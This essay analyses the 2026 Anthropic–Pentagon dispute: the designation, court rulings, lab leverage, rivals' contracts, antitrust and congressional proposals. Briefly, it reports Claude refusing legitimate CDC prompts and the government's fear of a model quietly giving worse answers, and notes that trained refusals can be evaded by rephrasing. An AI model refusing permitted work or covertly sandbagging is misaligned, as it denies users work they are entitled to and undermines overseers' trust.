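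Some customers went further than the law required. The Anthropic partner that switched to another model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration had a contract with Anthropic worth several million dollars a year. Neither section 3252 nor the Pentagon's section 4713 designation covered that work. The partner may have been responding to Trump's order or may have decided Claude was no longer worth the trouble.

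The larger loss did not happen. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose by more than $5 billion between the second and third quarters. Investors evidently overcame their doubts too, since the total the company had raised more than doubled between March and October.

This doesn't show the prediction was wrong, because most of the measures it depended on lasted at most 27 days before Lin suspended them in March. For the same reason, she gave little weight to the government's argument that Anthropic's later growth proved the company had suffered no stigma.

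The growth is better evidence about the effect of the section 4713 designation, which no court ever suspended. Anthropic did very well while the Pentagon was excluding it from its systems, so a lab with enough other customers can survive that. On this point the D.C. Circuit, which called the financial risk "contained" in April, was closer to the truth than Anthropic, which described a crippling blow. But the risk was contained partly because a court in California had already blocked the government's other measures.

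The designation's cost to Anthropic is harder to estimate. The company might have grown even faster without the designation. Its growth slowed in the third quarter, but users also disliked several of its models in those months, so the Pentagon cannot be blamed for the whole slowdown. A better test would compare the change in Anthropic's sales to defense contractors after March with the change in its sales to similar firms that do no military work.

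Defense contractors also had more freedom than many probably realized. According to Wiley Connect, the law firm Wiley's blog, government lawyers told Lin that the section 3252 designation would apply only where Anthropic was a formal subcontractor on a particular Pentagon project, but that the department could use other powers to forbid even general use of Claude in its work. A cautious contractor might therefore drop Claude everywhere, since keeping separate tools for military and civilian work is expensive and the contractor could lose a Pentagon contract over a mistake.

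The split between the courts also changes how well such a threat works. In the invented bargain between an agency and a lab, a designation cost the lab 40, and the threat could get the lab to drop its restrictions only if it expected to lose more than 20. Suppose 10 of the 40 comes from contractors who can no longer use the model in the agency's work and 30 from everyone else, and the courts will uphold only the exclusion from the agency's work. The lab then expects to lose 10, so the agency can still use the threat to lower the price of the restricted deal from 42.5 to 37.5, but it can't get the lab to drop the restrictions.

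The same exclusion might ruin a smaller lab. A startup that sells mainly to defense contractors could lose most of its revenue under section 4713 alone and might run out of money before a court ruled. The D.C. Circuit took more than six months to decide Anthropic's case, even though it had agreed to expedite it.

### What they cost the government

The Pentagon spent seven months replacing Claude, but an ordinary decision to switch suppliers would have required much of the same work. The designation added two lawsuits, expensive changes to contractors' products, and a legal position that the government found hard to maintain.

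Officials had to treat Anthropic as dangerous for the designation to be convincing. Lin took their continued negotiations and their interest in Mythos as evidence that they did not believe their own claims. An agency that calls a supplier a saboteur therefore has to give up the supplier's best products or weaken its case by using them.

Other suppliers learned that the Pentagon might do the same to them. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any "findings or process", and that some contractors did not know what to do about products that already contained work done with Claude. CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, warned in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the September ruling had left contractors more uncertain. Anthropic argued in its request for a rehearing that American companies now risk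 punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

The briefs that outsiders filed in the D.C. Circuit show that many people shared this worry. When the court considered the merits in the spring, its docket listed 15 briefs supporting Anthropic and one, by Thayer, supporting the government. Anthropic's supporters included former service secretaries, 149 former judges, civil liberties groups, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity. Rozenshtein, the law professor who has analyzed the Defense Production Act, also filed one. The number of briefs doesn't show who is right on the law, and they did not persuade the majority, but former military leaders and employees of rival labs had no obvious commercial reason to help Anthropic.

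Companies kept selling to the Pentagon after it designated Anthropic. Eight had signed up for its classified networks by May, about two months later. The designation may still have affected what suppliers charge or how much they invest in military versions of their products, but outsiders can't easily see either. It may also have persuaded other labs not to ask for restrictions, as intended.

Punishing a lab may also make people less willing to speak openly. Thirty-eight people who work on AI told Lin that the measures would "chill open deliberation" about how the technology could go wrong. The Pentagon relies on labs to warn it about the weaknesses of their models, and engineers may make those warnings vaguer after seeing a company punished for saying that its model was not ready for autonomous weapons.

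Lin inferred that the Pentagon's audience was other AI companies and defense contractors. If so, the punishment had to be public to deter them, but the public attacks were among the best evidence against the Pentagon in California. Unless a higher court overturns the September ruling, a future secretary could avoid creating such evidence by leaving out the social media posts and using section 4713 from the start. That would frighten fewer companies, but the excluded lab would find the exclusion much harder to challenge.

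## What can a lab withhold, and does refusal work when rivals will supply?

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms on February 26, 2026, and by May 1 eight other companies had agreed to supply the classified networks. A refusal hurts the customer only if the lab can limit what the customer does with the model it already has, or if the customer has trouble finding a replacement. Anthropic had almost no control over the copies it had delivered, and its rivals were ready to sell.

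### What still works after delivery

Labs have six main ways to limit how the government uses a model. The table lists them from worst to best by how well they hold up after delivery.

| Lever | What the lab can see | What it can stop | How the customer gets around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage restriction | Nothing on a classified network unless someone tells it | Nothing directly, though it can sue | Ignore the term, or insist on "any lawful use" |
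| Support staff | Whatever cleared staff see at work | New projects that need their help | Use a contractor's engineers |
| Updates | Feedback that the customer passes on | Fixes and improvements | Keep the old copy, or obtain the right to modify it |
| Trained refusals | Nothing | Requests that the model treats as forbidden | Rephrase them, or order a version that refuses less |
| Control of the hosting cloud | Prompts and answers, if the contract allows | Single requests or the whole service | Run the model elsewhere, or get a say over the filters |
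| Access to the next model | Whether the customer asks for it | The upgrade | Switch to another lab |

A usage restriction depends on the customer keeping its word. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could not view the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a deployed copy.

A lab that cannot see what its customer is doing has to ask, and even asking can be risky. According to Bot Mutiny, press reports about the role of Anthropic's technology in the January 3 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, said the company had raised concerns about the operation with Palantir. Anthropic, which gave the reports to the appeals court, suggested that there had been a misunderstanding. The Pentagon counted the question against Anthropic, and Michael wrote that the episode raised "material doubts" about whether the company would make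 its software stop working.

A lab that discovers a breach may not be free to stop work. Trope explains in *When Deft Hands Are Needed* that standard defense contracts, unlike most commercial ones, require a contractor to keep working while a dispute is pending. A contractor that stops anyway would probably be in breach itself. Officials would also record its conduct in a file that agencies consult before awarding new contracts. The July 2025 agreements with the labs are outside the standard procurement rules, so this requirement may not apply to them.

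Support staff give a lab a better view of how its models are used. OpenAI's agreement puts security-cleared engineers on site and keeps cleared safety researchers "in the loop", and either group might notice misuse that the lab would otherwise miss. But secrecy rules would prevent them from describing a classified operation to colleagues without clearance. Withdrawing these staff would slow new projects but not stop existing ones, and a contractor such as Palantir, which already knows the military's systems, could take over much of their work.

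Software firms can often put pressure on a customer by withholding updates, but this works poorly with a delivered copy of Claude, which does not change or degrade by itself. The Pentagon could keep using the copy for months, though it would gradually fall behind newer models. The Pentagon also wants to be able to upgrade models itself. In August 2025 it published a guide for its contracting officers on obtaining the intellectual property rights to modify AI systems, and Trope notes that the Pentagon may seek to do this without the original contractor. With those rights and the weights, another company could probably change how a model behaves, but could not easily turn it into next year's version.

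### The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention

Trained refusals last longer because they are part of the model's weights, so every copy includes them. They can also block people they weren't meant to block. In 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal agency that tracks epidemics. The CDC was using the commercial version of Claude rather than Claude Gov.

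Anthropic helped fix the problem and told Michael during the contract talks that it was "almost resolved". Lin found no sign that the CDC was dissatisfied with the result. Government lawyers still raised the incident in court, presumably because a similar refusal during a military operation could be dangerous.

The refusals gave Anthropic no bargaining power, because it had not aimed them at the CDC and it helped remove them. They were easy to notice, since the person typing the prompt sees the refusal. A model that quietly gave worse answers on certain subjects would be much harder to detect, and this is closer to what the government said it feared. But a lab caught doing that would have trouble selling to anyone.

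### Running the model on the lab's own terms

A lab keeps the most control over its current model if it never hands over a copy. If OpenAI's cloud filters work on classified traffic as they do elsewhere, OpenAI can block a single request without ending the contract, which Anthropic could never do with Claude Gov.

But this control depends on other companies' servers. When OpenAI signed its agreement, it was not yet on the Amazon cloud that the government uses, according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*. It had just announced a partnership with Amazon that could change this. A cloud company with its own Pentagon contracts may not want to help a lab cut the Pentagon off.

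The government can also bargain for control of a lab's safety filters. Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), which cites reporting by The Information. Google may therefore see more than Anthropic did and still have to let a request through.

Some people want to take this leverage away from labs altogether. In a Washington Examiner opinion piece, *Anthropic dispute proves sovereign AI is next economic battleground* (2026), the advocate Chuck Flint argues that agencies using AI at scale should have to show that they hold "the operational keys". Flint wants federal rules to require an option for customer-controlled deployment wherever AI handles sensitive data or critical infrastructure. The parties would agree on control, access and how to handle disputes before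 signing a contract. That would prevent a repeat of the Anthropic dispute, in which the Pentagon asked for new terms after it had come to rely on Claude. Flint's proposal would also leave a lab with little leverage beyond its model's trained refusals and its right not to sell the next model.

### The next model

A lab can withhold its next model by keeping the new weights, even if it cannot see or control anything on a classified network. Judge Katsas, who later wrote the Washington ruling, raised this at the May hearing, saying that everyone knew the Pentagon would need another model in three months and that AI by then "will be totally different from the AI of today", Axios reported. The September opinion held that the Pentagon could not rely on systems "trapped in amber".

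The judges worried less about Anthropic withholding a new model than about what it might build into one. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that, according to the majority, the Pentagon "reasonably feared" a change to Claude's design that would keep it from doing national security work. The judges had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but they held that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does".

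Lin gave much less weight to the fear about future versions, because the Pentagon tests each new model and decides when to install it. Her point is a good answer to the claim that the Pentagon had to act before hearing from Anthropic, but a weaker answer to Katsas, because a customer that rejects a bad new model still has only the old one.

The ability to withhold future upgrades is the leverage a lab keeps longest, but it also makes the government most nervous. If a lab hints that it may hold back an upgrade, the government has a reason to leave before the upgrade is ready.

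### What the other labs signed

The Pentagon had started lining up replacements before Hegseth's deadline. A defense official confirmed on February 23 that xAI had agreed to let the military use Grok in classified systems, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). xAI accepted the "all lawful use" standard that Anthropic was refusing.

OpenAI followed on February 27, the day of the deadline, and published part of its contract. The contract lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", but with limits. OpenAI's models will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The first version also barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, in line with existing legal authorities.

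OpenAI's weapons clause leaves the Pentagon to decide which weapons need human control. The Pentagon's current policy, Directive 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and does not ban autonomous weapons. If a lawful weapon needs no human control under that policy, OpenAI's clause does not forbid it. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* also observed that a statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not go as far as Anthropic's limit on fully autonomous weapons.

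OpenAI relies on cloud-only deployment to keep its models out of fully autonomous weapons, which it argues would need a model running on the weapon itself. This restriction rules out use on a drone that has lost its radio link, but it does not obviously rule out a model in a data center that picks targets and sends them to a drone over a network. OpenAI's own filters and staff would have to catch that use.

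The surveillance clause improved within days. On March 2 OpenAI announced new language under which the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons". The new language covers personal information the government buys from data brokers, which was close to what worried Anthropic. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement to use OpenAI's services.

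The new clause still has gaps. It applies only to intentional surveillance, and it begins "Consistent with applicable laws". Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) asked Hegseth in July whether the contracts allow "incidental, non-targeted surveillance", in which an agency collects Americans' data while looking for something else. OpenAI says the Pentagon already regarded mass domestic surveillance as illegal and had no plans for it. If so, the Pentagon gave up little by putting this in writing. But it had agreed to terms beyond "any lawful use", and two days later Michael told Amodei they were "very close".

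Google's agreement, reported on April 28, has weaker wording. According to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*, the two sides agree that the Pentagon "should not" use the system for mass surveillance inside the United States, or for autonomous weapons, "without appropriate human oversight and control". "Should not" is softer than "shall not". The oversight condition may also apply to surveillance, in which case the agreement would accept mass surveillance under appropriate human oversight and control. The contract also denies Google any right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making".

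Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called this "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". A Google spokesperson emphasized other uses, such as logistics, translation, fleet maintenance and cybersecurity, in a statement to the Washington Examiner (*Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*).

| Lab | Date | Surveillance of Americans | Autonomous weapons | Who controls the safety software |
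|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Terms in force until 2026 | No mass surveillance | No lethal autonomous warfare | Nobody at Anthropic after delivery |
| xAI | February 23 | Any lawful use | Any lawful use | Not public |
| OpenAI | February 27, revised March 2 | No intentional domestic surveillance, even with purchased data | Barred only where law or policy requires human control | OpenAI |
| Google | April 28 | "Should not" happen without appropriate oversight | "Should not" happen without appropriate oversight | Google, which must adjust it on request |

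Breaking Defense reported that the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies on May 1 and added Oracle a few hours later. In its announcement, the Pentagon gave the standard as "lawful operational use" and said almost nothing else about the terms. Fortune (2026) reports that Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted terms similar to OpenAI's and xAI's.

Warren asked whether all eight contracts were the same, and whether the Pentagon had offered any of the companies narrower terms than it offered Anthropic. The answer to the second question would help show who was unreasonable in February. If the Pentagon gave OpenAI a surveillance clause that it had denied Anthropic, it was objecting partly to Anthropic itself. OpenAI says it asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms and to try to settle with Anthropic, and that it does not know why Anthropic could not reach the same deal.

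The Pentagon presented the May agreements as a way to avoid "vendor lock", meaning dependence on one supplier. They were also useful in bargaining. Officials hoped the deals would push Anthropic to drop its reservations, according to a New York Times report quoted by Warren. One of the eight signatories, the startup Reflection, had not yet publicly released a model. Such a company cannot replace Claude right away, but its signing still shows Anthropic that more competitors are coming.

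### How good does the model have to be?

A restriction makes a model worth less to the customer, so a lab that insists on one has to offer a lower price or a better product to compensate. In the hypothetical bargain between an agency and a lab, the unrestricted model was worth 100 to the agency and the restricted one 85. Each lab needed a price of at least 30 to sell.

Suppose two rivals are willing to sell equally good models without restrictions. They undercut each other until the price is about 30, which leaves the agency with 70. To leave the agency as well off, the lab with restrictions would have to charge 15, which is less than the model costs to supply. It loses the sale, and the agency is hardly worse off for its refusal.

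Now suppose the rivals' models are worth only 80 to the agency. Buying from a rival at a price of 30 leaves the agency with a net gain of 50. The better lab can keep its restrictions and charge up to 35, because its lead is worth 20 to the agency and the restrictions reduce the model's value by only 15. If the agency instead puts that loss at 70, for fear that other suppliers will copy the restrictions, no realistic lead would be enough to make it accept them.

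Anthropic soon lost its lead in classified work, but a lab is in a much better position to insist on terms when it has a model like Mythos, which no rival could match at finding software flaws.

A refusal can also achieve something without stopping the customer. Anthropic could not, on its own, keep the Pentagon from using any AI for surveillance or autonomous weapons. But by refusing, it did keep Claude from doing work that it thought Claude would do badly, whatever its rivals did. Amodei gave both kinds of reason, and whether the refusal was worthwhile depends on which one is used to judge it.

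The refusal also made it riskier for a rival to accept the Pentagon's terms. Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* reports that ChatGPT uninstalls rose nearly 300% in the days after OpenAI's announcement. Claude overtook ChatGPT for a while as the top app in the United States. OpenAI revised its surveillance clause during this backlash, saying it wanted to make its principles as clear as possible. The backlash may not have influenced the revision, but it is hard to imagine OpenAI acting so quickly if Anthropic had quietly signed and left the public with no stricter terms to compare with OpenAI's.

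### Why the labs did not hold out together

OpenAI says several frontier labs generally share its red lines, two of which match Anthropic's. If so, the labs could in principle all have refused to supply the Pentagon without restrictions, and it would have had to accept them or use weaker software.

Competition makes it hard for a lab to refuse. Suppose three equally good labs share the agency's business, which brings a total profit of 45. If all three insist on the same restrictions, each earns 15. If only one drops them, it wins all the business but loses 10 through resignations and lost customers, so it ends up with 35. If the other two have already dropped theirs, the third earns 15 − 10 = 5 by joining them and nothing by holding out. Each lab does better by giving in, whatever the others do, so all three end up with 5 instead of 15.

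The restrictions would survive if each lab lost more than 30 by giving in, because then even winning all the business would not make up for the loss. Angry employees and customers increase that loss. The government can offset it by punishing the labs that hold out. In her dissent from the Washington ruling, Judge Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the defense secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat".

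### What antitrust law allows

Labs could prevent rivals from undercutting a refusal by agreeing that none of them will sell without the restrictions, but such an agreement would probably be illegal. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint refusal to sell except on common terms is a familiar example.

The closest precedent also involved a government buyer. In 1983 about a hundred private lawyers who defended poor people in Washington, D.C., stopped taking new criminal cases until the city raised their fees. The city soon gave in because it had no other lawyers to turn to. The lawyers argued that low fees were depriving their clients of a proper defense, but the Supreme Court held in 1990 that the boycott was illegal.

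AI labs could defend a joint refusal by arguing that they were not asking for more money. In 1982 the Supreme Court protected a boycott of white merchants in Mississippi because its organizers wanted civil rights, not a commercial advantage. The labs, however, would be competitors agreeing not to compete over something their customer cares about, and in 1978 the Court rejected an engineers' association's claim that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. No court has ruled on a joint refusal by AI labs. A judge might give their reasons more consideration than a demand for higher fees, but the refusal would still be legally risky.

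Another problem is that the Justice Department, which brings criminal antitrust cases, belongs to the same executive branch as the Pentagon. Michael has already named Justice Department enforcement as one way to keep AI companies in line. The labs would give the government a much better case than it had against Anthropic.

Each lab can still refuse alone, even if it knows its rivals object too. Labs can also lobby Congress together or support each other in court. Four technology trade associations filed a joint brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case in March. The Defense Production Act lets the president approve "voluntary agreements" between companies and gives participants a defense against antitrust claims, but a president is unlikely to approve an agreement to deny the government what it wants.

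OpenAI's request for equal terms is a more practical route. If the Pentagon offered every lab the same restricted contract, no lab could win business by dropping the restrictions. The Pentagon has little reason to agree, since it benefits when labs compete over terms. But it planned a working group with the labs and cloud providers, where the labs could ask for equal terms.

Labs could also develop a shared norm by testing their models and publishing the results. Each could independently report, for example, how often its model mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one. The Pentagon's own directive requires "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" of AI in autonomous weapons, so officials would find poor results hard to ignore. The labs would not have to agree to refuse anything, and the results would address the reliability question Amodei raised. Testing would not help with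 surveillance, where a more reliable model could be more dangerous.

### What employees can do

Employees are freer than their companies to organize a protest, and a lab that loses its best researchers may lose its lead. The best-known employee success came at Google in 2018, after more than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to leave Project Maven, which was using Google's AI to identify objects in drone footage. They warned that the work would "irreparably damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent".

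The protest changed who worked on Maven and what Google was willing to do, but it did not stop the work. Google finished its contract, which Trope thinks it probably had no right to cancel, and did not seek a follow-on. Maven continued without Google and is now the targeting system that Palantir runs. Google also kept working for the military on other projects, such as finding corrosion on Navy ships. The head of the Pentagon's Silicon Valley office said in 2019 that 60 companies had applied for its latest AI project.

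Pressure from employees was weaker in 2026. On April 27 more than 560 Google employees published a letter urging chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse classified military work. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* reports that news of the signed agreement came out within hours. Google told staff that it "proudly" works with the military. Fortune notes that Google could now point to rivals that had accepted the same standard, and to the legal and business risks of refusing it, which Anthropic's designation had made obvious.

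In February, Google left a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, Tom's Hardware reports. Turning down individual projects may be easier for a large company than fighting over a contract clause, because it does not challenge the Pentagon's authority over everything else. But the Pentagon can give the project to another company.

Employees of OpenAI and Google also supported Anthropic in court. They filed a brief in a personal capacity in the Washington appeals court on March 13, two days after Anthropic had asked it to suspend the company's designation, according to Clearinghouse. Antitrust law, which would stop a joint refusal, does not stop competitors' employees from petitioning a court together. The brief may have helped to show that the fear of punishment reached beyond Anthropic. But the employees were not withholding work,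 so it put no direct pressure on the Pentagon or on their employers. The court refused to suspend the designation on April 8, and Google's agreement with the Pentagon became public less than three weeks later.

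## Who should set the limits on government use of AI?

A lab that refuses a military use on its own usually loses the work to a rival, and labs that refuse together risk breaking antitrust law. That suits the Pentagon, which thinks suppliers should have no say over lawful uses. Anthropic thinks a supplier should be able to refuse without the government punishing it. A third group wants Congress to decide instead of the Pentagon or the labs.

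### The case for elected government

Voters choose the president, who commands the armed forces and can fire the defense secretary, but they did not elect Amodei. This is why Hegseth objected so strongly to what he called a veto. Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, writes that the terms of war should come from "those most accountable to the American people", not from "profit-seeking corporations".

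Thayer accepts that a company may criticize the government or turn down its business, but objects to one that becomes "embedded in military systems while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". The military can plan without a lab that stays out, but if a lab sells with conditions, officers may come to depend on its product and then find that they can't use it when they need it most.

The best example of a company limiting a government's use of its technology is from 2022, when Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, to support an attack on Russian warships near Crimea. Musk said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in escalating the war. His judgment may have been reasonable, but it meant that one businessman limited a military operation in another country's war.

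People who like Anthropic's two limits might dislike another company's. For example, a lab could refuse to help defend an ally because the lab's owner has investments in the country that is attacking. A rule that protects suppliers who refuse would protect that lab too.

### The case for letting suppliers refuse

Anthropic argues that AI removes a practical limit on the state, which used to need an enormous number of people to watch everyone. In his January 2026 essay, Amodei called it "frighteningly plausible" that a government could generate a list of everyone who disagrees with it. He also warned that AI could help a government find disloyal groups early and crush them.

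The ACLU and CDT, two civil liberties groups, quote that passage in a brief supporting the company, attached to their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026). They call the Pentagon's promise to stay within the law "cold comfort" and argue that AI companies have every right to warn about surveillance. On this view, the lab's objections are useful because it knows what its model can do and where it fails. Trade associations worry, for more commercial reasons, that the government could treat any supplier the same way.

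A company has refused the government before. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, the phone company Qwest reportedly declined to give the National Security Agency its customers' call records without court approval, while larger companies handed theirs over. The refusal did not stop the program, but it apparently kept Qwest's customers out of it. In 2008 Congress gave companies that had helped with warrantless surveillance immunity from lawsuits, so they faced few consequences for cooperating.

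### The case for Congress

The law professor Rozenshtein and several senators, most of them Democrats, think Congress should set the rules. A contract negotiated by Hegseth and Amodei binds one department and one company, and their successors can renegotiate it. A law can cover every agency and lab, and Congress has to pass it in public.

Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, told defense officials at a hearing, "We have really no guidelines for you all, really no law", and blamed Congress "on a bipartisan basis", according to Newswav's *One of the lawmakers in illegal orders video introduces bill*.

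The obvious weakness of leaving these limits to Congress is that it often fails to act. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which lets agencies collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants, lapsed on June 12 after repeated deadlocks. The intelligence agencies had wanted it renewed, and a law that restricts them would presumably be harder to pass.

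### Does existing law cover surveillance with AI?

The Pentagon says it should set the limits. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal". If he is right, Anthropic's restriction on such surveillance was unnecessary, but accepting it would not have stopped the Pentagon from doing anything it wanted to do.

The ACLU and CDT argue in detail that he is wrong, or at least that he is using "mass surveillance" in a narrow sense. Much of their argument is about data that agencies buy. Phone apps collect their users' locations, brokers compile the records, and the government is a large customer. In a 2021 memo, the Defense Intelligence Agency acknowledged that it had been buying location data from American smartphones for two and a half years. Its analysts needed only internal approval to search the data. The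 military has also bought data from a company whose code was in a weather app and a popular Muslim prayer app.

The main privacy statute for stored records, passed in 1986, requires a warrant, court order or subpoena when an agency demands certain records from a phone or internet company. It does not cover an agency that buys similar information from a broker. A Pentagon manual treats anything the public can buy as "publicly available". In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled in *Carpenter v. United States* that police needed a warrant to get seven days of a suspect's phone location records from the phone company. The Defense Intelligence Agency calls that decision "narrow" and says it doesn't address purchases.

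These purchases began before today's AI models, which make the data much more useful. A purchased dataset may contain the movements of thousands of phones but no names. A model can help match each phone to a person, add browsing records and social media posts, and produce in moments a profile that would have taken a team of analysts weeks. Government documents confirm the purchases, but the public knows little about how agencies now use AI on the data, so the brief's claims about that use are less certain.

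The executive branch also decides, often in secret, what counts as lawful. For nearly a decade, the National Security Agency collected records of almost every phone call in the country because the government interpreted a law covering records "relevant" to an investigation as allowing it. The public learned of that interpretation only after Edward Snowden leaked documents in 2013. People who suspect the government is watching them have trouble suing because they usually can't prove it. In practice, "any lawful use" can therefore mean any use that government lawyers approve, until a leak exposes it or a court rules it unlawful.

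Anthropic's restriction would have closed only part of this gap, because the Pentagon could still have bought the data or analyzed it with another model. The brief also cites reporting that Anthropic had not objected to the use of Claude on information collected under FISA, which can include Americans' messages. That may have been a sensible compromise, but a company and a government department reached it in private.

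The law on weapons has fewer gaps, because the laws of war apply whatever software an army uses. But the American rule on human judgment is a Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites a Congressional Research Service analyst who explains that the policy does not require manual control of each strike, so a person can assess the situation and decide to deploy a weapon that then operates by itself. Because Congress has not written the rule into law, it can change within months. On June 5 Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days.

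On surveillance, Anthropic and its supporters make the stronger case when they argue that it is not enough for the government to obey the law. But that does not mean a supplier should set the additional limits.

### Is a general restriction a veto?

The word "veto" can mean either a general restriction or an approval right. Under a general restriction, the buyer and seller agree in advance that the product may not be used for a certain purpose, and officers plan around that. Under an approval right, someone at the company decides whether a particular operation can go ahead. Thayer's objection is persuasive against an approval right, but much less so against a limit the Pentagon accepted when it signed the contract.

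The military operates under many general limits, including the contractors' restrictions on repair data. The Pentagon could answer that those limits protect a firm's revenue, while Anthropic's are based on its view of how the country should fight. An officer who can't use a tool has the same problem either way, but may reasonably worry that a moral limit, unlike a commercial one, will expand over time.

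The main difficulty is deciding what a restriction covers. Suppose an intelligence unit wants to find out who has been photographing an air base, so it searches the locations of 10,000 phones that were nearby. Someone has to decide whether that counts as mass surveillance. If the unit must wait for Anthropic to decide, the company has operational control, regardless of the contract's wording. The officers keep control if the Pentagon's lawyers decide and Anthropic can only sue later.

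Anthropic's contract left the officers in control, because the company had no way to intervene. Anthropic's offer to consider exceptions by phone would have given the company some control. A better contract might define the forbidden uses more precisely, let a Pentagon official decide urgent cases, and have an independent reviewer with a security clearance check those decisions afterwards.

### Is it enough that the Pentagon can buy elsewhere?

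When Anthropic is accused of holding a veto, its supporters often reply that the Pentagon can choose another supplier, which it did in about seven months. For ordinary work, that remedy is sufficient and much less damaging than a designation.

Being able to switch to another lab is not enough when only one lab has what the military needs, or when a war leaves no time to test a new model. It would also fail if every lab adopted the same limit. A few executives would then have set a national policy that no legislature had voted on, even if each had decided independently. The government could still pass a law, train its own model or try to compel a lab, but all of these take time.

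The reply also creates a problem for supporters of Anthropic's refusal, because the easier a lab is to replace, the less its refusal restrains the state. They can't easily argue both that the refusal barely hindered the military and that it protected Americans from surveillance. A replaceable supplier can still warn the public and cause some delay. Without this dispute, few people outside the industry would have known about the "any lawful use" clause, and OpenAI might not have revised its own contract.

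A warning like that is still worth having, and the government can suppress it only by punishing refusal. The case against punishing a lab is therefore stronger than the case for giving a lab a lasting say in policy. The Pentagon can replace a lab that criticizes it without trying to ruin that lab.

### A captured state or a coerced industry

Each side fears a different concentration of power. The Pentagon's supporters worry that officials could become unable to act against the wishes of a company they depend on, while Anthropic's supporters worry that the government could force every lab to supply whatever it asks for.

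At present, forcing AI labs to comply would probably concentrate power more than letting them refuse. The government can already arrest people and deploy troops, and unconditional access to every leading model would add to its power. Labs don't have those powers, and if one withholds its model, several rivals can replace it.

Replacing officials with AI would weaken a long-standing restraint on governments, their need for people to carry out orders. In 2004, senior Justice Department officials threatened to resign over part of StellarWind, a warrantless surveillance program that began soon after September 11, and President George W. Bush changed the program. If software had been doing most of the work, fewer people would have known enough to object. Limits trained into a model or written into the contract for its use are a crude substitute for conscientious officials, but they may be among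 the few restraints left.

Thayer could reply that voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. That is a serious point, but voters can't judge a secret program, and a government that used AI to track its opponents might become harder to remove. Companies also face checks, since customers and staff can leave and regulators can intervene.

The comparison would change if one lab had a large lead for a long time. A company that was, for a year, the only one able to break an important code might ask for much more than a usage restriction. So might a company that controls several things the military needs. SpaceX already launches military satellites, runs a satellite network and owns xAI.

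The two failures can occur together. An administration could punish the labs that argue with it and come to rely on those that don't. The owners of the labs it relies on would then have unusual influence over policy. The government would face little resistance from its suppliers and might find it hard to refuse their requests.

### What Congress has proposed

Congress usually regulates the military through the National Defense Authorization Act, one of the few bills it passes every year. The act for fiscal 2026 included almost two dozen AI provisions. One requires the Pentagon to tell Congress within 30 days of waiving Directive 3000.09. Another requires a standard method for assessing AI models, but Basumallik and colleagues note that it isn't due until June 2027, and the Pentagon has until January 2028 to assess its major systems. The requirement also covers only systems with at least 500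 users a year, which could leave out a powerful model that a small targeting team uses.

The Senate committee's bill for fiscal 2027 goes much further. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the bill would direct the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, but with conditions. Commanders would have to keep "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a system, and the system would have to record how it selected its targets. AI could not decide to launch a nuclear weapon. The Pentagon's testing office would check that systems work in realistic conditions, although the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

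Most of this comes from the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by Chris Coons and Jack Reed, the senior Democrats on the Senate's defense spending and armed services panels. Coons's office connected the bill directly to the Pentagon's attempts to blacklist AI companies (*Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards*, 2026). Republicans on the committee accepted the language into their draft, so legal limits have some support in both parties.

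An exemption in the Coons-Reed bill makes its limits looser than they first appear. The bill would bar the Pentagon from using AI to track or profile people in the United States without a warrant, "regardless of the origin of the data used", which seems to cover purchased data. But the same sentence exempts "activities conducted in accordance with applicable provisions of law". A Pentagon lawyer would say that buying data is exempt because it breaks no law, while an opponent would say that the exemption covers only activities that a law specifically permits. If the Pentagon's reading won, Congress would have banned little except surveillance that was already illegal, which is roughly the Pentagon's starting position.

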